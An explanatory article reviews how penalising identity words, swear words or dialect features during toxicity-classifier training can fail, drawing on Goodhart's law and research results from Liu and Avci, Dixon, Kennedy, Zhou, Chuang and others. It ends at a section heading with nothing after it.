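# Goodhart's law in classifier training: how penalising a feature can weaken the target concept

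## What is proxy failure in classifier training?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as toxic and acceptable comments. Its developers can rarely measure directly whether it learned the distinction they intended, so they choose a proxy, a quantity they can compute, and train the classifier to do well on that too. Proxy failure occurs when the proxy improves but the classifier gets worse at the intended distinction, or keeps its original fault in a form that the proxy does not detect.

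Proxy failure is well documented in comment filters. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a neural network on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.7% of which human raters had marked as toxic. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085, although neither sentence is toxic. Liu and Avci explain that identity terms were correlated with toxic labels in the training data, so the network treated the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. The obvious remedy is to add a penalty during training whenever "gay" moves the score. Liu and Avci did this for a list of identity terms, and the two sentences then scored 0.141 and 0.144. However, a filter can improve on these two sentences without getting better at detecting toxicity.

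### Concept, features and reliance

The target concept is what the developers want the classifier to detect, which here is toxicity as people would judge it after careful thought. The raters' labels approximate this concept and are sometimes wrong.

A core feature, such as a threat or a demeaning comparison, is part of the target concept. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the concept. The word "gay" is spurious in "I am gay" but core in a comment that uses it as an insult, which is a problem for any remedy based on a fixed list of words.

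A classifier's reliance on a feature is how much its prediction would change if only that feature changed. Swapping "gay" for "straight" in one sentence moved the score of Liu and Avci's first network by 0.83, so the network relied heavily on that word, at least in that sentence.

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data that the classifier meets in use. It matters most here when it changes how a feature correlates with the label. Suppose "gay" appears mostly in abuse in the training comments but mostly in ordinary conversation on the site that installs the filter. A rule that treats the word as a sign of abuse will work well in training but flag harmless people on the site. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a similar medical case. A model trained on data from pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of hospital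 readmission for those with asthma. Asthma raises the danger, but the asthma patients in the data had received better care. A hospital that used the model to allocate care would have withdrawn the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

### The penalised loss

Training means lowering a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's outputs depart from the labels. The standard procedure, gradient descent, works out for each weight in the network how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. It shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. A developer who wants something besides agreement with the labels therefore adds a term:

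L = L_classification + λ · L_proxy

The first term, L_classification, is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The second is the proxy penalty, and λ sets its strength. A change of weights that lowers L_proxy by one unit reduces the total loss as long as it raises L_classification by less than λ. Both terms stand in for the target concept, which does not itself appear in the sum.

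The content of L_proxy depends on the chosen stand-in. Take a word list first. A linear classifier gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, so L_proxy can simply be the sum of the squared weights of the listed words. A neural network has no single weight for a word. There the developer can replace the listed word and square the change in the output:

L_proxy = Σ (f(x) − f(x̃))²

where f(x) is the toxicity score of comment x, and x̃ is the same comment with another word in place of the listed one.

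An attribution is a score aᵢ that an explanation method gives to feature i for its share in a prediction. A penalty on attributions has the form

L_proxy = Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where tᵢ is the score that the developer would like to see. This is Liu and Avci's penalty, with tᵢ = 0 for the identity terms and no penalty on other words. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, generalise the idea to any differentiable function of the attributions, for example one that grows when neighbouring pixels of an image have unequal scores.

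A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a comment mentions a sexual orientation, from the main network's internal representation (the numbers the network computes before producing its output). Here L_proxy increases as the probe predicts the property better. Gradient descent needs a smooth quantity, and accuracy changes in jumps, so developers can use the probe's loss with the sign reversed: L_proxy = −L_probe. Training the network until the probe does no better than guessing is one way to attempt concept removal, which means changing a representation so that no probe can predict the property from it. Liu and Avci say that such methods are unstable and reduce accuracy on the main task, but they make this criticism while discussing earlier work and did not test such a method themselves.

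### How attribution methods score a feature

An attribution penalty acts on the values produced by one method, the guided attribution. Developers may check the result with other methods that the penalty doesn't use. Four kinds of score are common in this literature, and they measure different things.

Attention weights come from a layer that many text networks contain. For each word t the network computes a hidden state hₜ, a list of numbers that describes the word in its context, and a score sₜ. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the hidden states:

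αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)  and  h = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

The final layer computes the prediction from h. The weight αₜ measures the share of word t's hidden state in that average, an intermediate step, rather than the word's effect on the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested how closely the two are related. In recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. On the same data, it was between 0.65 and 0.7 in simpler networks whose hidden states do not mix information from different words. When they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" in one negative film review, the prediction stayed at 0.01.

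Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises their view that attention can be one plausible explanation of a prediction without being the only one. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to interpret a finished network. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to train against the attention weights, since they can change this much without changing the output, which makes them a poor means of controlling it.

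The input gradient is the slope of the output with respect to a feature:

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how steeply the prediction responds to a very small change in feature i at this particular input. This idea fits text somewhat poorly, because a network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient describes a tiny shift in those numbers. No other word's embedding is that close to the one for "gay", so the gradient describes a change that no writer could make.

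Input-times-gradient multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Input-times-gradient estimates how much the output changes because a feature has its present value instead of zero, by extending the slope at x in a straight line back to zero. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the formula this way, as the first-order part of f(x) − f(0). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) classes the bare gradient as a local attribution and input-times-gradient as a global one, meaning that input-times-gradient describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. The estimate is exact for a linear function but can be far off for a curved one.

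Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, replace the slope at one point with the average slope along a path:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is a baseline input, which for text is often an all-zero embedding, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line from the baseline to the input x. The score measures how much feature i contributes to the change in output from baseline to input. The scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

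A one-feature example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how the methods differ. Let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Researchers call the flat region saturation. The output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and the feature is responsible for all of the difference. But the input gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function is flat there, so input-times-gradient gives 2 · 0 = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients give 2 · ½ = 1, the right answer.

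Integrated gradients can slow training considerably. When Liu and Avci approximated the integral with 50 steps, their training time rose from one minute to thirty. The scores also depend on choices that the classifier does not determine. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ rising from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3, integrated gradients credit x₁ with the whole change, whereas an older rule from the economics of cost-sharing gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues grant that the preference between these answers is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and they warn against treating attributions as causal effects. Reliance, as defined above, is a causal effect because it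 describes how the output would change if the feature changed. An attribution estimates that effect, with an accuracy that varies with the method and the input.

### An early attribution penalty

Ross and colleagues wrote one of the founding papers on training against attributions; Erion and colleagues credit them with the first penalty of this type. (A paper of 1992 by Drucker and Le Cun had already penalised input gradients, but across all features alike.) Their penalty is

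L_proxy = Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

where ŷₙₖ is the probability of class k for example n, and Aₙᵢ is 1 if an expert has marked feature i as irrelevant to that example and 0 otherwise. They preferred a penalty to simply deleting the marked features, on the ground that experts' marks may be imprecise.

Their best-known test uses handwritten digits. They added a small grey patch to a random corner of each image. Its shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without patches. When they penalised the gradient inside the patches, test accuracy returned to the level of the clean data.

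Ross and colleagues trained networks on tiny colour images in which either of two rules gave the correct class, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the networks consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising the corners made them switch to the top-row rule, and intermediate penalty strengths produced a mixture of the two. Penalising both regions reduced accuracy to chance. The corner penalty could steer the networks to another adequate rule only because the images contained one.

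The penalty's weight, λ, can be difficult to choose. Developers normally pick such a setting by accuracy on held-out data, but if that data has the same spurious pattern, a network that exploits the pattern will score higher. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the two terms of the loss are of similar size, which happened at about 1,000 in their experiments. Liu and Avci used a million, but the two figures are not comparable because the penalties have different units. If λ is far above the balanced value, the classification term has little effect and the network's predictions are no better than chance.

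These results are good evidence that an attribution penalty can work, but they come from cases where the experimenters had built the spurious feature themselves and knew exactly where it was. Ross and colleagues also argue only that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. The flat function example does not meet that condition.

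### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general worry is older than neural networks. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities that when a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure".

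*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal G, can observe only a metric M, and selects states of the world with a high M. The paper does not discuss penalised classifiers, so the following application is inferred from its definitions. The regulator is the developer, the states are the possible settings of the network's weights, G is how well the network detects toxicity, and M is high when L_proxy is low.

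In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M also tends to select for positive noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same spread, a state with M = 4 has an expected G of only 2, but a higher M still means a higher expected G. With heavier-tailed noise, the relation can turn negative among the highest scores, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). This variant always applies to classifiers whose attribution scores are penalised, because those scores are imprecise estimates of how much the classifier relies on a feature. On its own, it would make a penalty less useful than it looks, but seldom harmful.

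In the extremal variant, a relation between metric and goal that holds over observed states breaks down beyond them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which can read systematically low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. Among networks produced by ordinary training, low attribution on "gay" may well accompany low reliance on it. A large λ drives the weights to settings that ordinary training would never reach, and the earlier correlation provides little evidence about those settings.

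Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator intervenes on the metric in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the metric without teaching anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from systems that score written answers, where informative answers tend to be long but lengthening an answer does not make it informative. Of the four variants, this one best describes a proxy penalty, because the penalty is an intervention on the metric. Gradient descent changes whichever weights lower the loss most easily. If flattening the function around the training comments lowers the input gradient more easily than ending the classifier's reliance on the word, gradient descent will flatten the function.

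Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that exploits the metric for its own goals, like the people in the colonial Indian story who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. A classifier trained by gradient descent has no goals of its own and no knowledge of the developer's intention, so it is misleading to say it "cheated" when training only found parameters that gave a low loss. Users who respell insults to get past a comment filter are real adversaries, but they act on the finished filter and play no part in its training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* likewise treats adversarial Goodhart as a concern for more capable systems than the ones it studied.

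### Three gaps between the penalty and the goal

A developer who adds a proxy penalty assumes that the penalised feature is not part of the concept, that a lower penalty means the classifier relies less on the feature, and that relying less on it means better predictions. Each assumption can fail separately.

The first gap is that the listed feature may be part of the target concept. A list of identity terms includes "gay" whether a commenter uses it as a self-description or a taunt. Liu and Avci acknowledge this limitation in their method, which makes the classifier disregard identity terms even when a commenter uses one as an insult. In such cases, the penalty works exactly as the developer specified, and that specification causes the loss of detection.

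The second gap is that the measure may miss the classifier's reliance on the feature. If the word "gay" has pushed the score onto a flat part of the function, the input gradient is zero and penalising it has no effect, even though swapping the word would still change the score a lot. Measures based on swapping can also miss reliance, because they test only the replacements someone thought to try.

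The third gap is that even a real drop in reliance may not improve predictions. When the comments a classifier is used on resemble its training data, a spurious word helps it predict, and dropping that word lowers accuracy. The penalty improved accuracy in the digit experiment because the designers had made the patches random in the test data. The network may also start relying on another spurious feature that occurs with the first. Erion and colleagues report a related trade-off in image recognition. Their penalty for uneven attributions lowered test accuracy on a standard set of small photographs from 93% to 85%, but at high levels of added noise the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. Which network is better depends on the images it will have to classify.

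## What happens when a toxicity classifier is penalised for using listed words?

Most experiments on this question date from 2017 to 2021. Researchers first used small convolutional networks and later BERT, a 2018 language model that developers can fine-tune for classification. The error rates below are therefore a poor guide to the much larger language models that can moderate comments in 2026. The causes of success and failure may carry over better, because many lie in the training data, the word lists and the tests rather than in the network.

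### How identity words came to predict toxicity

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault in the Wikipedia filter to word counts. They trained on 127,820 comments, which raters had marked as toxic if they were rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic:

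P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 · 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment containing "gay" was therefore about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. By the same calculation, roughly 38% of comments containing "homosexual" were toxic, but only 11% of those containing "black", which was almost uninformative. A network that flagged every training comment containing "gay" would have been right about most of them. Dixon and colleagues note that their networks could also use the surrounding words, but that too few examples required it. By the same figures, only about 270 harmless comments in the training set contained "gay".

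They treated this as a shortage of data and added harmless examples. For each of the most affected terms, they added passages from Wikipedia articles until the share of toxic texts among those containing the term fell to the dataset average. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. They added 4,620 passages in total. Raters checked 1,000 of them and found 99.5% to be non-toxic.

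To test the result, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything" (non-toxic) and "I hate all ⟨identity⟩" (toxic). They filled the slot with terms from a list of 51 and obtained 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t they computed the false-positive rate FPRₜ, the share of non-toxic sentences that the classifier flags, and added up its distance from the overall rate:

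false-positive gap = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The false-negative gap is the equivalent measure for the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses. The balancing data reduced the false-positive gap from 74.1 to 52.9 and the false-negative gap from 36.7 to 30.7. A control network trained with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages had a false-positive gap of 77.7, so the improvement came from the identity words in the added text, not the amount of text. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the AUC (the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one) fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

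Balancing therefore required few resources and did little harm, but it left more than two thirds of the false-positive gap. These gaps also measure only how unevenly a classifier treats the terms, so a classifier that missed attacks on every group equally often would have a false-negative gap of zero, however many it missed.

### Replacing the words or penalising them

Liu and Avci used comments from the same source to compare their penalty on integrated gradients with the simpler remedy of replacing every identity word with a single placeholder token. The classifier was a small convolutional network that scans a comment in windows of two to four words. They also trained a network using ten times the usual weight for errors on comments with identity words, and they fine-tuned an already trained network with the penalty for a few more passes through the data.

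The table gives their results. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags). The false positives and false negatives are shares of all comments that contain identity words.

| | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity words | False positives | False negatives | False-positive gap, templates | False-negative gap, templates |
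|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | .728 | .692 | .011 | .057 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on errors | .739 | .704 | .012 | .055 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Replacement | .607 | .528 | .008 | .081 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | .752 | .697 | .008 | .058 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added by fine-tuning | .720 | .660 | .007 | .064 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The F1 scores and error shares together imply that about 13% of the comments with identity words were toxic. The ordinary network's false-negative share of .057 therefore means that it missed about 43% of the toxic ones. The network missed just over 60% with replacement, about 43% with the penalty, and about 48% with late fine-tuning.

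The penalty reduced the mean attribution of "gay" on the test comments from .272 to .000. Before the penalty, the words with the most similar embeddings to "gay" were insults and swear words. Afterwards, the nearest neighbour was the padding token used to fill out short comments, which suggests that the network had learned to treat the word almost like padding. On the templates, the disparities between identity terms almost disappeared.

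The effect was much smaller on real comments than on the templates. Among 1,000 real comments with identity words, the penalty reduced the number of harmless comments the network flagged from 11 to 8, while the number of toxic comments it missed barely changed, from 57 to 58. Testing only on the templates would therefore greatly overstate the improvement.

The gain in overall F1, from .728 to .752, is less certain. Liu and Avci averaged five runs and report a maximum variance of .012. Taken literally, that is a standard deviation of about .11, several times the gain. They also tried penalty strengths from 1 to 100 million and chose one by its F1 on held-out comments. The experiment therefore shows what the penalty can do at a well-chosen strength, since one that damaged F1 was unlikely to be selected.

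### Why replacement cost more

Liu and Avci suggest that replacing the listed words with a single token removes useful information. Once "gay" and "teenage" have become the same symbol, a network cannot learn that people use "gay" as an insult far more often than "teenage". Nor can a three-word window pick up "you're so gay" as abuse, because the same three symbols also stand for "you're so teenage". The penalty leaves the words in the text, so the network can still use one where doing so reduces the classification loss by more than the added penalty. Liu and Avci therefore compare replacement to a hard deletion and their own method to a soft one.

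This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for all of the damage. Replacement lowered false positives among comments with identity words from .011 to .008, but raised them over the whole test set from .010 to .014. The additional false positives must have come from comments without identity words. Replacement did not change the text of these comments, so it could have affected them only by changing the weights the network learned. The network may simply have trained less well.

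Other researchers found smaller losses. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) applied the same kind of replacement to a convolutional network trained on Wikipedia comments. They report no significant harm to accuracy, though they mention trade-offs between clearing harmless comments and catching toxic ones. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deleted identity words from the training comments of a BERT classifier, and its F1, averaged over the toxic and non-toxic classes, rose from .815 to .828. Neither overall score isolates attacks that contain an identity word, where Liu and Avci found the greatest loss. Still, Liu and Avci's figure of .607 for replacement probably overstates the overall loss a developer should expect.

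### What the templates leave out

After replacement, "I am gay" and "I am straight" are the same string, so any classifier must give them the same score. The gap of 0.00 follows from the design and would appear even if the classifier flagged nothing. AUC is more informative because it depends on separating toxic from harmless sentences. On the templates, AUC was .885 for the ordinary network, .930 with replacement and .952 with the penalty.

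In the templates, the identity word also never affects whether a sentence is toxic. "I hate ⟨identity⟩" is toxic and "Being ⟨identity⟩ is wonderful" is not, whatever word fills the slot, so a classifier can ignore the word without losing accuracy on these sentences. The templates include no sentences in which the identity word is itself the insult, which is where penalising it should do the most harm. They also use the kind of words the penalty was designed to neutralise, so a good result is little evidence of how the classifier treats identity words outside the list.

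Liu and Avci acknowledge that templates may reflect the biases of the people who write them. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues instead used a large set of real online comments in which annotators had marked references to identities. Real comments include insults that template writers would not think of, but their toxicity labels still depend on the raters' judgement.

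### When swapping the word should change the label

Garg and colleagues studied a penalty for scoring a comment differently when one identity word is swapped for another. Without the penalty, their classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The penalty adds λ · |g(x) − g(x′)| to the loss, where x′ is the comment after the swap and g is the log-odds of toxicity, which the network converts into a probability at the last step.

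The two scores should agree for this pair, but arguably not for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because people use "gay" and not "straight" as an insult in this way. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and warn that forcing equal predictions on them can harm the more vulnerable group.

A short calculation shows the cost. Suppose that the labels are correct, so that only "That's so gay" counts as toxic, and that the network can score the two sentences independently. The loss for the pair is

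L = log(1 + e^(−g)) + log(1 + e^(g′)) + λ · |g − g′|

where g belongs to "That's so gay" and g′ to "That's so straight". Setting the two slopes to zero gives a toxicity probability of 1 − λ for the insult and λ for the other sentence, as long as λ is below ½. At λ = 0.3 the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. From λ = ½ upwards both are 0.5, and the classifier can no longer tell the sentences apart. In a real network the sentences share their weights with thousands of others, so the numbers will differ, but the direction will not.

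Garg and colleagues propose applying the penalty only to comments that raters marked as non-toxic. A harmless comment that mentions one group usually stays harmless when another group is swapped in. A toxic comment is more likely to use a stereotype about a particular group, so the swap can remove the insult. The restriction exempts most pairs whose two versions differ in toxicity, and it requires no additional labelling. However, the penalty still applies to insults that the raters missed.

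### Penalising a word's average effect

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, addressed the same difficulty through their choice of attribution method. They trained BERT to classify hate speech using posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, and separately using sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The classifier flagged a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans as hate speech, apparently because it contained the word "black".

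A simple way to score a word is occlusion: cover it up and record how much the prediction changes. If a penalty pushes that change to zero in every training text, the word can no longer matter in any of them. Kennedy and colleagues preferred a variant, Sampling and Occlusion, which covers the word in many different contexts and takes the average:

φ(w) = E[ s(x) − s(x without w) ]

Here, s is the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", and E is the average over versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the words near w. The penalty is λ · Σ φ(w)², summed over the group names in the text. A word can have a large effect in one context and still have an average effect close to zero. The penalty therefore discourages the classifier from treating "black" as hateful in general, but still allows the word to affect the score in combination with others.

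They compared this penalty with deleting the group names from training and test texts. The list had 25 words for Gab and 10 for Stormfront. To measure false positives, they collected *New York Times* articles that contain these words and assumed that none was hate speech. They used 12,500 articles for the Gab classifier and 5,000 for the Stormfront one. The percentages are averages over ten runs.

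| | Hateful Gab posts missed | News articles flagged (Gab classifier) | Hateful Stormfront sentences missed | News articles flagged (Stormfront classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 33% | 22% | 46% | 8% |
| Words deleted | 40% | 10% | 43% | 8% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 31% | 17% | 46% | 6% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 31% | 10% | 46% | 5% |

On Gab, deleting group names halved the false positives on news but made the classifier miss more hate speech. The stronger penalty reduced false positives by the same amount without increasing the misses. On Stormfront, deletion did not increase the misses, so the harm from removing group names depends on the data. The evidence from Gab is only moderately strong, because the share of missed posts varied between runs with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, as large as the difference between ordinary training and deletion.

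The stronger penalty lowered precision on Gab to 64%, compared with 70% for ordinary BERT. In the test set of 1,586 posts, this means the classifier wrongly flagged about 143 harmless posts instead of about 107, even though it flagged fewer news articles. At λ = 0.1, the number of wrongly flagged Gab posts hardly changed, but results on the news articles improved less. A developer who measured success by the news articles alone would have picked the stronger penalty and missed the additional false positives on Gab, where the filter was to run.

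Kennedy and colleagues also compared the words with the highest average scores before and after the penalty was added. Group names such as "muslim" and "mexican" dropped out of the top 20. "Poisoned", "rotting" and "infection" entered it, which they take as a sign that the classifier had learned to recognise dehumanising language. That seems right for these three words, but "stayed", "ought" and "alive" also entered the top 20, and they have no obvious connection with hate speech. The classifier may have replaced some spurious words with others.

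### Rewarding toxic words when data is scarce

An attribution term can also encourage a classifier to use listed words. In another experiment, Liu and Avci set the target attribution to 1 for a list of toxic words, so that the loss fell as the network relied on them more. They intended the list to make up for a lack of training data. They trained on samples of different sizes, starting with 1% of the comments (about 950, of which roughly 90 were toxic).

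The added term changed the attributions as intended. With 5% of the data, the mean attribution of "hell" was .002 after ordinary training and .673 with the term. Accuracy improved clearly at 1% and 5% of the data. The benefit shrank as the data grew, because the ordinary network learned to use the same words without it.

Liu and Avci compared both networks with a rule that flags any comment containing a word from the list. The rule was more accurate than either network on the smallest samples, and both overtook it only with more data. Much of the early gain therefore came from moving towards the rule. The word list was a good proxy here, better than anything the network could learn from 90 toxic examples, but it would have been a poor one on a site where people swear in friendly conversation.

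### Swear words and dialect

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, measured how often a classifier flags harmless tweets that contain listed words. They used 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic, and RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. Their list separated neutral identity words such as "gay" and "Muslim", potentially offensive identity words, including slurs, and swear words that refer to no group. The ordinary classifier flagged 10% of the harmless tweets that contained a neutral identity word and 65% of those that contained a swear word. The rate for potentially offensive identity words was 86%, but it seems to be based on only about 14 harmless tweets, because the published rates for this category are all close to multiples of one fourteenth.

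Zhou and colleagues then tested methods that had reduced reliance on spurious features in other language tasks. One method trains a simple classifier on only the counts of listed words and combines its predictions with the full network's during training. Where the word counts already predict the label, the full network gains little from using the same words. The developers discard the simple classifier after training. This method adds no explicit penalty, but it has the same purpose as one and also depends on a list.

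Penalising the classifier for using listed swear words reduced its false-positive rate on tweets containing them from 65% to 44%. However, F1 on these tweets fell from 97 to 88. Fewer false positives alone would have raised F1, so the classifier must have missed many more toxic tweets. Overall F1 fell from 92 to 86. The false-positive rate for neutral identity words, which were not on the list, rose from 10% to 14%.

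Swear words are often harmless, but they are abusive often enough that a classifier loses real evidence of toxicity by ignoring them. Zhou and colleagues also used a set of 3,000 sentences in which the toxic ones contain almost no swearing, for example "Cheese is made by french people who smell". The network trained not to rely on listed words did better on these than the ordinary network, but no classifier did well.

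Another approach was to train only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a network to learn. This lowered the false-positive rate for neutral identity words from 10% to 6% and kept overall F1 at about 93. The false-positive rate for swear words fell only from 65% to 62%.

The classifier's reliance on dialect was harder to reduce than its reliance on single words. African American English differs from other varieties in spelling, grammar and idiom as well as vocabulary, so no list of words can cover it. The ordinary classifier flagged 16.8% of the harmless tweets that a topic model (a statistical model of which words tend to occur together) had assigned to this dialect. The method with the simple classifier, which was now given the estimated dialect instead of word counts, reduced this to 16.1%. Training on the hardest third reduced it to 13.7%.

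Zhou and colleagues also examined tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of the tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. The classifier trained on the hardest third flagged 11.7% and 6.4%, fewer in both groups, but the ratio rose to 1.84. These tweets had no toxicity labels, and the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

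The likely reason is that the labels were biased. Annotators had seen each tweet without its author or the conversation around it, and they marked some ordinary expressions of the dialect as toxic. A method that keeps those labels still trains the classifier to reproduce them, even if it adds a penalty on a feature. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the labels. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite tweets in the dialect associated with white Americans, and relabelled a toxic tweet as harmless if a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the authors checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them.

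Training on the new labels lowered false positives on the dialect to 12.7% and the ratio between African American and white authors to 1.53, the best results in the study. Overall F1 fell by less than a point, but this drop is hard to interpret because the test labels had the same bias. Zhou and colleagues advise against using the automatic rewriting in practice and recommend annotators who speak the dialect.

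### A reply that selects its own evidence

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, replied with a method that does not penalise listed words directly. One network selects some of the words in a tweet, and two classifiers predict the label from the selected words alone. One of the classifiers also receives a hint: which kind of listed word the tweet contains, or which dialect it is in. If L₁ is the loss without the hint and L₂ the loss with it, training adjusts the selecting network to lower

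L₁ + L_reg + λ · max(0, L₁ − L₂)

where L_reg keeps the selection short and in connected stretches. Suppose that "gay" predicts toxicity in some kinds of tweets but not in others. The hint then helps, L₂ falls below L₁, and the last term grows until the selection drops the word. An open threat predicts toxicity everywhere, so the hint adds nothing and the threat can stay.

On the tweets Zhou and colleagues used, this reduced the false-positive rate for neutral identity words from 8.4% to 3.4%, while overall F1 fell only from 91.7 to 91.0. The version with dialect hints also reduced false positives on African American English from 16.9% to 14.0%, but the version with word hints raised them to 19.6%.

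The method did more harm than the overall F1 suggests. On tweets with neutral identity words, F1 fell from 90.1 to 85.5 even though false positives more than halved, so the classifier must have missed more of the toxic tweets that mention these groups. Chuang and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of such tweets and to labelling errors. The way they chose the final network may also have contributed. Among the versions whose F1 on held-out data was within three points of the best, they took the one with the fewest false positives. In one of their examples, the selecting network discarded the offensive words from a tweet about beating a former partner, and the classifier labelled the tweet harmless, although the ordinary classifier had flagged it.

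When Chuang and colleagues simply deleted all the listed words, the false-positive rate on tweets with neutral identity words such as "gay" more than doubled, from 8.4% to 18.3%, and F1 on these tweets fell to 86.0. They suspect that other words carried the same association with toxicity, because no list can include them all.

### Words missing from the list

Greco and colleagues tested how many identity words a fixed list misses. They took a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and used integrated gradients to find the 400 words that contributed most to its toxic predictions. A list of 51 identity words from earlier research matched 9 of them. Two experts independently marked 72 and 66 as referring to a characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo marked 93, including less direct words such as "headscarf". A developer who penalised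 only the words on the fixed list would have missed most of these identity words.

Longer lists don't fully solve the problem. Greco and colleagues deleted the 93 words from the training comments, retrained the classifier and repeated the analysis. The new top 400 contained 40 identity words, of which 19 were not among the original 93. A larger share was new in a classifier that judged the sentiment of posts about the 2019 Indian election. Of the 200 words that contributed most to its negative predictions, 16 referred to identities before the deletion and 16 afterwards, but only two were the same. These counts are a rough measure, because the ranking always includes 200 words and a new one may have only a slight effect. They do show that a developer who checked only the deleted words would have judged both deletions successful.

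In 2022, Attanasio and colleagues tried to avoid using a word list by proposing a penalty that makes a network spread its attention more evenly over the text, on the theory that a network that attends to more of the context will depend less on a few stereotyped words. In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) found that this does not hold in general. On tweets labelled for sexism, spreading the attention gave the fairest version of BERT, but concentrating it gave the fairest version of RoBERTa. If the few words that receive the most attention are free of stereotypes, spreading the attention can bring in stereotyped words. Zayed and colleagues therefore spread or concentrate the attention after training, depending on which improves fairness. They measured fairness by switching the gender words in template sentences, so the choice of setting still depended on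 a list.

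## Why can removing one feature weaken the concept?

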